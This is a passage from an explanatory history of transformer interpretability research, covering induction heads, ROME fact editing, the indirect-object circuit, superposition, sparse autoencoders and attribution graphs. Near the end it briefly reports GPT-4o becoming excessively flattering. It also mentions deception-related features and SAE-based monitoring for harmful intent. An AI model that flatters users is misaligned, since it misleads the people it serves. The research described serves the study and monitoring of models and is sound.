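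The split also makes the model easier to analyse mathematically. A researcher can run the model once, save every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns held fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, apart from the normalisation, because the attention patterns are the only other non-linear part of an attention-only model.

### Path expansion

A model built from sums and matrix products can be multiplied out. For one attention layer, this gives

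logits at i = W_U·W_E·tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ · (W_U·W_OVʰ·W_E) · tⱼ

Each term is a path from a token to a prediction. The direct path, W_U·W_E, passes through no head, so it can only reflect which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each remaining term runs through one head and links three tokens: an earlier token the head attends to, the current token, and the token whose score changes. Elhage and colleagues called these triples skip-trigrams and searched the multiplied-out matrices for the largest entries. They found many cases of copying, in which a token raises the probability that it will occur again. Measured by the matrices' eigenvalues, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mainly copying.

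The QK and OV circuits could also explain some mistakes. One head raised the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit compares only "keep" with "in" or "at", and the OV circuit links only "keep" with "mind" or "bay", so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

How well this explains a one-layer model is debatable. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the multiplied-out OV matrix of a single head has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding to looking at the weights of a giant linear regression, where they knew what every number did but there were far too many to keep in mind.

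For a model with two layers of 12 heads each, the expansion has (1 + 12) × (1 + 12) = 169 terms. These are one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 paths through a head in each layer. Removing the contribution of all 144 two-head paths together made the model's predictions only slightly worse. But first-layer heads can also influence the second layer by changing where its heads read from. A second-layer head's attention can depend on more than the two tokens it compares if a first-layer head's output becomes part of its query or key. The model used this to carry out an algorithm that a one-layer model can't.

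### Completing a repeated name

The standard example is the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, where "The Dursleys" occurs several times. The model's vocabulary splits it into the four tokens "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". If "urs" and "leys" first occur at positions 21 and 22, and the model has reached a second "urs" at position 61, it should predict "leys". The model has two layers, each with 12 heads of 64 dimensions, and a residual stream of 12 × 64 = 768 dimensions.

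In the first layer, one head attends mostly to the previous token. At position 22, it reads from position 21 and adds a 64-dimensional message about "urs" to the residual stream. The vector at position 22 now encodes both "leys" and the fact that "urs" came just before it.

In the second layer, an induction head at position 61 forms a query from the current token, "urs", and compares it with the keys at positions 1 to 61. The key at position 22 includes the message from the first layer, so part of the attention score is

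(W_E·urs)ᵀ · W_QK(induction) · W_OV(previous token) · (W_E·urs)

Training has shaped these matrices so that this term is large when the tokens on both sides are the same. Suppose, for illustration, that it gives position 22 a score of 8 and each of the other 60 positions a score of 0. Position 22 then receives e⁸ / (e⁸ + 60), or about 98%, of the attention. The head's OV circuit copies the token at that position. If full attention would add 5 to the logit for "leys", 98% adds 4.9, which multiplies the odds of "leys" relative to any token whose logit is unchanged by about 134.

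A one-layer model can't do this in general, because the key at position 22 would contain nothing about "urs". It could copy "leys" only if it had learned during training that "leys" often follows "urs". The induction head doesn't need those statistics. Elhage and colleagues tested this with random tokens repeated three times, a kind of text the model had never seen, and the induction heads still attended to the token that came next in the pattern. The matching and copying matrices of every induction head also had strongly positive eigenvalues, as the proposed algorithm requires. Both the heads' behaviour and their weights therefore support the proposed mechanism, though the model had no MLP layers.

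Elhage and colleagues later corrected a diagram showing how strongly each second-layer head draws on each first-layer head. Their library for speeding up calculations with large matrices had reordered a matrix product inside a norm, which is valid for eigenvalues but not for the norm they were computing. The faulty version happened to respond strongly to induction and filtered out most other connections, so the model looked simpler than it was. In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The connection to the previous-token head remains as important as before, so the basic mechanism is unchanged.

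The induction head also helps with the earlier dispute over attention as an explanation. Its attention map correctly shows which token the head copies, "leys" at position 22. But the head attends there because of "urs" at position 21, which receives almost none of its attention. A gradient may not reveal "urs" either, because once nearly all the attention is on one position, a small change in the key hardly changes the attention.

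### What carried over from convolutional networks

Elhage and colleagues concluded that the approach used on InceptionV1 needed significant rethinking for language models. Convolutional networks had nothing like attention heads. The residual stream had no preferred axes, which ruled out some ways of studying it. The weights in a QK circuit act on two inputs at once, the current token and the one it might attend to, whereas a weight between two curve detectors acts on one. Researchers also had no existing method for multiplying out paths, because even residual convolutional networks, the most similar design in wide use, apply non-linear functions to their running sum or whenever a layer reads from it.

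But convolution and attention have more in common than this suggests. A convolution adds up contributions from fixed relative positions, with a separate weight matrix W_v for each offset v:

(W ∗ x)ᵢ = Σᵥ W_v · xᵢ₊ᵥ

A set of attention heads adds up contributions from whichever positions they attend to:

yᵢ = Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ · Wₕ · xⱼ

If each head always puts all its attention on one fixed offset, the formulas for attention and convolution are identical. A 5-by-5 filter corresponds to 25 such heads, and a previous-token head corresponds to the offset −1. Convolution is therefore a special case of attention. Attention also allows heads that attend to, for example, the previous verb, whose distance from the current word varies.

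The curve circuits were readable only because their weights were arranged spatially. Elhage and colleagues proposed sorting a transformer's weights by attention head, as one sorts a convolution's weights by position. Researchers could then still explain a component through the weights that feed it, provided they first worked out what each head attends to and what the components at either end of the connection represent. They usually couldn't work out what MLP neurons represent.

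### Induction heads in larger models

In March 2022, 57 months after the transformer was introduced, the same group looked for induction heads in ordinary transformers. For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, ranging from one layer to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They could not trace weights through MLP layers, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head had to attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and raise that token's logit.

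"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examined whether induction heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. It measured in-context learning by how much lower the model's loss was on the 500th token than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. At a difference of 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window. Neither change took place in one-layer models.

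In the same period, the models became better at finishing "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier instances of "Mrs" had preceded "Dursley". An induction head would make the same error.

Two changes could coincide because both depend on a third, such as the model learning to combine its layers at all. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key from the position before it:

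kⱼ becomes s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. The mixing replaces the previous-token head, so an induction head needs only one layer. With this change, one-layer models showed the sudden improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before. One-layer models have no layers to combine, so this result weakens the rival explanation, at least for small models.

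The most direct evidence came from removing heads. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. For the larger models, the researchers had no complete set of removals and at most 15 snapshots of each model's training, compared with 200 for the small ones, so changes that happened at the same time are weaker evidence there. They found heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that passed the random-token test and also performed more abstract tasks. One attended to the matching word when a sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category in an invented labelling task. Olsson and colleagues described their case for large models as correlational, which seems right. Their results show that induction heads exist in such models and contribute something to in-context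 learning, but not that they account for most of it.

Later work has filled in part of this. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports removing all the induction heads from three language models as they predicted artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did far worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. This is causal evidence from models of a useful size, though only for artificial sequences. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues explained mathematically when an induction head emerges during training, for a minimal task and a modified transformer. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible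 weights, and found that only three of those dimensions matter for the head's emergence. The training time before the head emerges grows with the square of the text's length.

### Tracing and editing a fact

Other researchers skipped the small models. In February 2022, at 56 months, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, extends the activation patching that Vig and colleagues had used to study gender bias. It needs three runs:

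1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the experimenters save every internal activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but set one activation, at one position and layer, back to its clean value.

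The effect of that activation is

indirect effect = P(Seattle, restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, the residual stream after layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token, in runs of ten neighbouring layers, had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Activations just before the prediction also mattered, as expected, and attention was more important there.

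Meng and colleagues then blocked the MLP layers at that token from responding to the restored vector. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers no longer helped, which suggests that these early vectors act through the MLP layers above them. Blocking attention had no comparable effect. They proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network look up properties of the subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence.

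To test the proposal, they tried to change a fact by editing one such layer. They treated the layer's second weight matrix, W, as a memory that returns a value vector v when given a key vector k. (These keys and values are unrelated to those in attention.) The key k* is the average activation inside the layer when the subject's name ends, taken over 50 random openings. The value v* is a vector that makes the model predict the new fact, found by optimisation with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the subject is. Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, then replaces W with

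Ŵ = W + Λ·(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − W·k*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*, so the memory now returns the new value. The formula disturbs the other memories as little as possible by using the matrix C, which is estimated from Wikipedia text and records which keys the layer usually receives. The idea came from image models, where Bau, who had also led *Network Dissection*, had rewritten a convolutional layer in the same way in 2020. The convolutional layer required step-by-step optimisation, but the transformer's MLP layer has an exact solution, so the change of architecture made the tool simpler.

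In a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the target answer 99.8% of the time, up from 22.2% before editing. But ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so this figure is weak evidence of where the model stores its facts. Meng and colleagues relied more on a harder set of false statements. They reported that, on this set, ROME's edits carried over to rephrased prompts without affecting other subjects, while rival methods failed at one or the other.

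A successful edit is weaker evidence of where the model stored a fact than it seems. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact equally well. If so, an edit could succeed at a layer that never held the original fact.

It is also unclear whether ROME edits facts. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) noted that earlier evaluations had gone no further than simple paraphrases, and added tests of symmetry and synonymy. If an edit makes a model treat Rome as the capital of Canada, the model should also answer "Rome" when asked to name Canada's capital, whichever of the two the edited statement began with, and an edit about a toothache should hold for a synonym. In both GPT-2 XL and the newer LLaMA-2 7B, ROME scored much lower on these tests than on the edited statement. The paper concluded that such edits change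 an association between particular words, which looks more like a sometimes brittle pattern of token expression than like knowledge. Causal tracing still shows that the middle MLP layers contribute to the prediction, but neither tracing nor editing establishes that a fact is stored in one layer as a unit that someone can look up and replace.

### The indirect-object circuit

A two-layer model built for study is not closely comparable to a real image classifier such as InceptionV1. A stricter count runs to the first circuit for a natural behaviour in a public language model, published in November 2022, 65 months after the transformer paper. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The 65-month gap is still shorter than the 87 months between AlexNet and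 the first convolutional circuits.

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small assigns a much higher probability to "Mary" than to "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. Wang and colleagues traced this behavior to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

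When the model reaches the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first one and record its position. Two induction heads produce the same signal using previous-token heads. At the end of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads ("S" for the sentence's subject, John) pass this signal to the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend less to "John". On average, the name movers put 59% of their attention on "Mary", and they copy that name to the output. The signal mostly carries the position of the repeated name, not its identity. Altering the recorded position reduced the logit gap between "Mary" and "John" by at least 88% as much as disabling the S-inhibition signal did, while swapping in a different name at the same position reduced it by less than 8% as much.

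Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with a refinement of activation patching called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced what one head passed directly to a chosen later component with activations from a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the gap shrank, that connection mattered. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on.

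When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. These backup heads copy little while the name movers are working, so an experiment on the intact model would miss them. Wang and colleagues suspected that the model had learned this redundancy from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random. Two further heads consistently lowered the score of the right name, perhaps because this reduced the penalty for confident mistakes during training.

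The redundancy made it hard to say whether the circuit was complete. Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside it with its average activation and found that the remaining 26 heads preserved 87% of the gap. But a smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the two opposing heads, came even closer to the full model. They therefore added a stricter test, which disables the same set of heads K in both the circuit C and the full model M and compares the remaining gaps, F:

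incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

For random sets, and for whole classes such as all the name movers, the difference was small, while the smaller circuit failed. However, a search for the worst sets found a difference of 3.09, almost as large as the original gap of 3.56, and the smaller circuit did about equally badly. The model therefore has other ways of solving the task that the 26 heads don't capture. The account also leaves out the MLP layers. Disabling any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but disabling all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task.

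Knowing the circuit did let the researchers predict a failure. If the model rules out whichever name appears twice, repeating the right name should cause errors. After they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a mention of John instead had no such effect. They admitted that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, and that the S-inhibition heads behaved in ways their analysis didn't cover.

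In a February 2023 note on the article by Elhage and colleagues, Olah described the circuit as complex but pointed out that the analysis covers only a narrow range of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on this task, well below 99.3%. The lower figure probably reflects a stricter measure, which requires the model to rank "Mary" above every other word and not just above "John". If so, the circuit explains the choice between the two names but not everything that goes into a correct answer.

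Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained small models on a symbolic version of the task and found that one layer with two attention heads was enough. Most of the 26 heads in GPT-2 small's circuit therefore probably reflect how the model learned to handle names while also learning everything else in its training text. Researchers have also used the task to study Mamba, a state-space model with no attention heads.

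## 2022 to 2026: from uninterpretable neurons to tools for production models

By the end of 2022, researchers had traced transformer circuits consisting mainly of attention heads, but the MLP layers remained largely unexplained. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, and in 2021 Elhage and colleagues warned that they could probably explain less than the remaining third without understanding MLPs, because many attention heads interact with them. They thought the clearest way forward required individually interpretable MLP neurons, but they had found few.

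Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. InceptionV1 had some polysemantic neurons, but many of its neurons responded to one recognisable thing. Neurons of that kind seem to be rare in large language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that attention heads can be polysemantic as well. If so, a transformer's built-in parts are poor units for explaining it, and researchers need another way to divide it up.

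### Storing more features than there are dimensions

In September 2022, 63 months after the transformer paper, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how superposition can produce polysemantic neurons. They generated artificial data, so they knew every feature in advance. Each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A very small network squeezes n features into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

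h = W·x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b)

Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

loss = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ·(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can keep one feature and ignore the other, or store both in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1]. With the second option and no bias, an input of (0.8, 0) becomes h = 0.8. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives (0.8, −0.8), and ReLU turns this back into (0.8, 0). An input of (0, 0.6) also comes back intact. But (0.8, 0.6) becomes h = 0.2 and comes back as (0.2, 0), which is wrong for both features.

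Storing both features therefore reduces error only if they rarely occur together. If they are equally important and each is present 10% of the time, they coincide in 1% of inputs, and storing both gives an average squared error of about 0.003. Keeping one feature and always guessing the average of the other gives an error of about 0.031, nine times as large. If both features are always present, keeping one is better, with an error of 0.08 compared with 0.33 for storing both. ReLU is essential because it removes the negative interference. A purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

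With five features and two dimensions, the trained network kept only the two most important features when all five were always present. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent 80% of the time), it stored four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 adds about 0.31 (cos 72°) to each neighbour's output, and a negative bias can filter out small amounts like this. Larger networks have room for many more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

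*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) used the same toy model to distinguish partial superposition, in which some features overlap and the network drops others, from full superposition, in which it represents them all. The difference matters for interpretability because no method can recover a feature from a layer's activations if the layer doesn't represent it.

The toy model shows that superposition can happen and when it helps, but it relies on the assumption that features are sparse. Elhage, Hume and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the results would apply to real networks.

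One possible remedy was to train language models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried this by forcing fewer neurons to be active at once, in the extreme case only one, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explained the result with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally likely features, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly but otherwise has to guess among three, for an average loss of ¾·ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The loss function used for language models can therefore favour a neuron with two meanings even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture wouldn't be enough, so the remaining option was to separate the features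 after training.

### Sparse autoencoders

A method for doing this on transformers already existed. In March 2021, 45 months after the transformer paper, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, applied dictionary learning to BERT. They assumed that each activation vector x is approximately a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary Φ:

x ≈ Φ·α, with every αᵢ ≥ 0

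For each vector x, an algorithm searches for the coefficients α that minimise ½‖x − Φα‖² + λ·Σαᵢ. The second term penalises the coefficients, so most of them end up at zero. The algorithm then adjusts the dictionary Φ to fit the vectors better, and repeats both steps. Yun and colleagues learned one dictionary for all 12 layers because they reasoned that each layer adds to the output of earlier layers.

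One dictionary entry responded to "left" as a verb, as in "he left the outsiders". At the input, it didn't distinguish the verb from other uses of the word. By layer 4, a classifier using only this entry's coefficient identified the verb with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech. Another entry responded to measurements followed by a conversion, such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". In layers 4 and 6, none of the 200 words that activated it most fitted this pattern, but 64.5% did in layer 8 and 95.5% in layer 10. A probe finds only the properties its designer thought to label, and few linguists would have thought to label this pattern.

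Yun and colleagues changed the input to check such interpretations, but their experiments didn't test whether BERT used the features. The method also has to run a search for every vector. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a small network that computes all the coefficients in one step. For an activation vector x, feature i has a direction eᵢ that detects it and a direction dᵢ that writes it back:

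fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + aᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)·dᵢ

loss = average over x of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σᵢ fᵢ(x)·‖dᵢ‖ ]

The constants aᵢ and b are learned too. The first part of the loss penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the network could reduce the second part without using fewer features, by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ correspondingly long.

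In a 2022 blog post, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed using sparse autoencoders to address superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried several standard forms of dictionary learning before choosing sparse autoencoders, a simpler form that could handle very large datasets. They also worried that a more powerful method might recover features that the model itself couldn't access. A sparse autoencoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at separating features as the model is.

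In September 2023 (75 months), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, with results for two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They scored features automatically. GPT-4 described each feature from texts that activated it, a language model used the description to predict the feature's activations on other texts, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

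In the early layers, the features scored far better than single dimensions, random directions or those found by two older statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. By layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the last layer the features had almost no advantage. Scores also varied widely between features. Among the first five in layer 1, one for the letter W scored 0.55, while one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so its description was useless.

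Cunningham and colleagues tested some features causally with the indirect-object task. They patched selected feature activations from a sentence with a different name into the original run. If c are the original activations, c̄ the patched-in ones and F the selected set, the residual stream becomes

x′ = x + Σ over i in F of (c̄ᵢ − cᵢ)·dᵢ

It took fewer changes to these features than to principal components to move the output a given distance towards the other sentence's output. In a separate test, removing a feature for apostrophes mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token.

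A month later, Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, then trained sparse autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from its MLP layer. They focused on a run with 4,096 features. Some features corresponded to clear-cut sets of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, and they argued that the typical feature was interpretable. However, they found no satisfactory single number for judging whether a sparse autoencoder had worked, which later became a serious problem.

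Nobody knew whether the method would work on a large model until May 2024, when Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. This was the same model Anthropic was then selling, released 11 weeks earlier. They trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 2% of the features in the smallest autoencoder and 65% in the largest were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest therefore had roughly 12 million working features.

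Nearly all of one feature's strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and weaker ones were on similar bridges and other monuments. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge, which is direct evidence that the feature affects the output. They chose their most detailed examples because those features were easy to interpret, so the examples are weak evidence about the average feature. They also found features related to deception and power-seeking, but cautioned that a model can represent lying without lying.

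In August 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. It covered every layer of the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters and some layers of the 27-billion version. This let researchers study features in an openly available model without training their own autoencoders.

Gemma Scope also used an improved activation function, JumpReLU. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explained in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies, that the penalty in the original loss shrinks the estimated strengths of active features. For a single feature with true strength a and a direction of length 1, the estimate f that minimizes the loss (a − f)² + λf is a − λ/2, which is always too low. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and leaves any value above it unchanged.

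| Work | Months from June 2017 | Model | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | 45 | BERT, all 12 layers | More than the 768 dimensions |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 75 | Pythia-70M and 410M | Twice the number of dimensions in the main comparison |
| Bricken and colleagues | 76 | One-layer transformer | 512 to 131,072 |
| Templeton and colleagues | 83 | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | About 1, 4 and 34 million |
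| Gemma Scope | 86 | Gemma 2 | Over 30 million in total |

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation vector but not the computation that produced it. Transcoders, which Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, describe the computation. A transcoder takes an MLP layer's input x and tries to produce the layer's output:

MLP(x) ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)·dᵢ

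The equation looks almost the same as before, but features now replace the layer's neurons. Each feature reads one direction from the residual stream and writes another back. Multiplying the direction one feature writes by the direction a later feature reads shows how strongly the first affects the second, much as the weights between two curve detectors do in InceptionV1.

In March 2025, 93 months after the transformer paper, Anthropic used transcoders to trace computations in a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It published the method as *Circuit Tracing* and the findings as *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The procedure produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on a single prompt:

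1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The version for Haiku had 30 million features.
2. Run the original model on a prompt. Replace its MLPs with the active features, hold the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values, and add error terms for whatever the features miss.
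3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With the attention patterns fixed, these contributions simply add up, just as they did in the attention-only models of 2021.
4. Remove weak connections, group features with similar meanings, and test the resulting account by changing those features in the original model.

For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model had therefore used an intermediate step that never appeared in its output. When Haiku wrote a couplet, features for a candidate rhyme such as "rabbit" were active before it began the second line.

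Anthropic's researchers said that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples came from that quarter. Even a successful graph covers only part of the computation. It leaves the error terms unexplained, and because the procedure fixes the attention patterns, it can't show why a head attended where it did. Still, the method was the first broad attempt to trace MLP computations in a large production model, and researchers could test its results by intervening on the model.

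### Whether this was catching up

By 2024, research on transformers was ahead of the earlier work on convolutional networks in dealing with superposition, because sparse autoencoders offered a partial answer to it. Its explanations of individual circuits are less complete. Researchers understood the curve circuits in a convolutional network well enough to rebuild them by hand, and attribution graphs of transformers fall well short of that.

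The closest match for a transformer with MLP layers is probably a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed in January 2023. It had learned to add two numbers a and b and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. The network represented each number as an angle and combined the angles with trigonometric identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

Few people would have guessed this method in advance. But the network did only one task, whereas InceptionV1 was a general image classifier.

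The sharpest criticism of sparse autoencoders concerned their usefulness. In March 2025, seven months after releasing Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from testing whether they help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations did almost perfectly. Probes that used a few sparse autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests. Probes on activations reconstructed by the autoencoders also lost accuracy, which suggests that the autoencoders had discarded relevant information. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025 it announced a wider shift from complete reverse engineering to practical safety problems. It would start with the simplest method that might work and measure progress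 on concrete tasks.

Other comparisons favoured simpler methods. Lamsiyah and colleagues described a benchmark for making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Adding a direction calculated from the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the same approach using sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods worked at different layers, so the features may not account for the whole gap. In text classification, an apparent advantage for sparse autoencoders shrank when researchers compared them with stronger probes on the original activations.

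Some of the trouble comes from the loss function. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues described a failure they called feature absorption. Suppose the model represents "short" as s + t, where s and t are perpendicular vectors of length 1, s means "begins with S", and t stands for the rest of the word's meaning. Separate features for s and t incur a penalty of 2λ, while a single feature for "short", pointing along s + t, incurs only √2·λ (about 1.41λ) and reconstructs the vector just as well. Training therefore tends to produce the single feature, and the "begins with S" feature doesn't activate on "short". Someone using that feature to find words beginning with S would miss "short" without knowing it, and a feature for deception could miss cases in the same way.

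The features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, varying only those weights. Only about 30% of the features recurred across runs. A feature can describe something real in the model even if another run divides the activations differently, but this variation makes it hard to argue that either run has found the model's own units.

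Tests on artificial data, where the true features are known, show a similar sensitivity. Lamsiyah and colleagues cited an experiment with 128 true features and a popular type of autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of features active for each input. The autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the true features when it kept 20 active but 23.4% when it kept 50, and nobody knows the right number for a language model.

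In several settings, sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights received interpretability scores similar to those for trained transformers. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a high average score isn't enough to show that an autoencoder has captured learned computations.

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that successful interventions can also mislead. The direction a researcher patches may combine a part that tracks a concept but doesn't affect the output with a part that can affect the output but is normally inactive. Patching then causes the first part to activate the second, which changes the answer through a route that the unmodified model doesn't use.

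The main reply to the DeepMind results is that DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on the wrong kind of problem. Someone who already knows what to look for, and has labelled examples, can train a probe. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it may be more useful for finding things that nobody thought to look for, like the unit conversions in BERT. This defence is reasonable, but it gives up much of the method's appeal for monitoring known risks. Sharkey and colleagues defined understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. By that definition, performance on practical tasks is a fair test, though detecting a known concept is only one such task.

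Lamsiyah and colleagues argued that much of the disagreement comes from treating four questions as one: whether the method recovers the true features, whether people can interpret them, whether the model uses them, and whether they help with a task. Features can meet one of these criteria and fail another. One 2026 study improved search across languages by removing features that identify the language of a text, but this shows only that the features were useful for that task.

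Researchers have also since questioned whether every feature is a single direction. In October 2025 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text of a fixed width. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve in its activations, and attention heads compare this position with the width of the line. Sparse autoencoder features divide the curve into many overlapping segments. Each segment is easy to interpret, but a list of them doesn't show that they form a single curve. The researchers had to look beyond these features to produce what is one of the most complete accounts of a behaviour in a production model.

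Reviews of the field agree that the tools are unfinished. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that the field still had "considerable distance to cover" towards most of its goals. Barez and colleagues credited sparse autoencoders with extracting features from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024, but listed dead features, duplicates, absorption and instability among the method's failures. They also warned that the gap between models' capabilities and people's understanding of how they work could widen as models grow. Interpretability tools for transformers could therefore match those for convolutional networks and still fall further behind the newest models.

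Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defended the field against most criticisms. He argued that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living organisms, which biologists are not deterred from studying. But he conceded that he had no success story in AI safety. When GPT-4o became excessively flattering, OpenAI found the problem by observing the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of circuits or features played a part.

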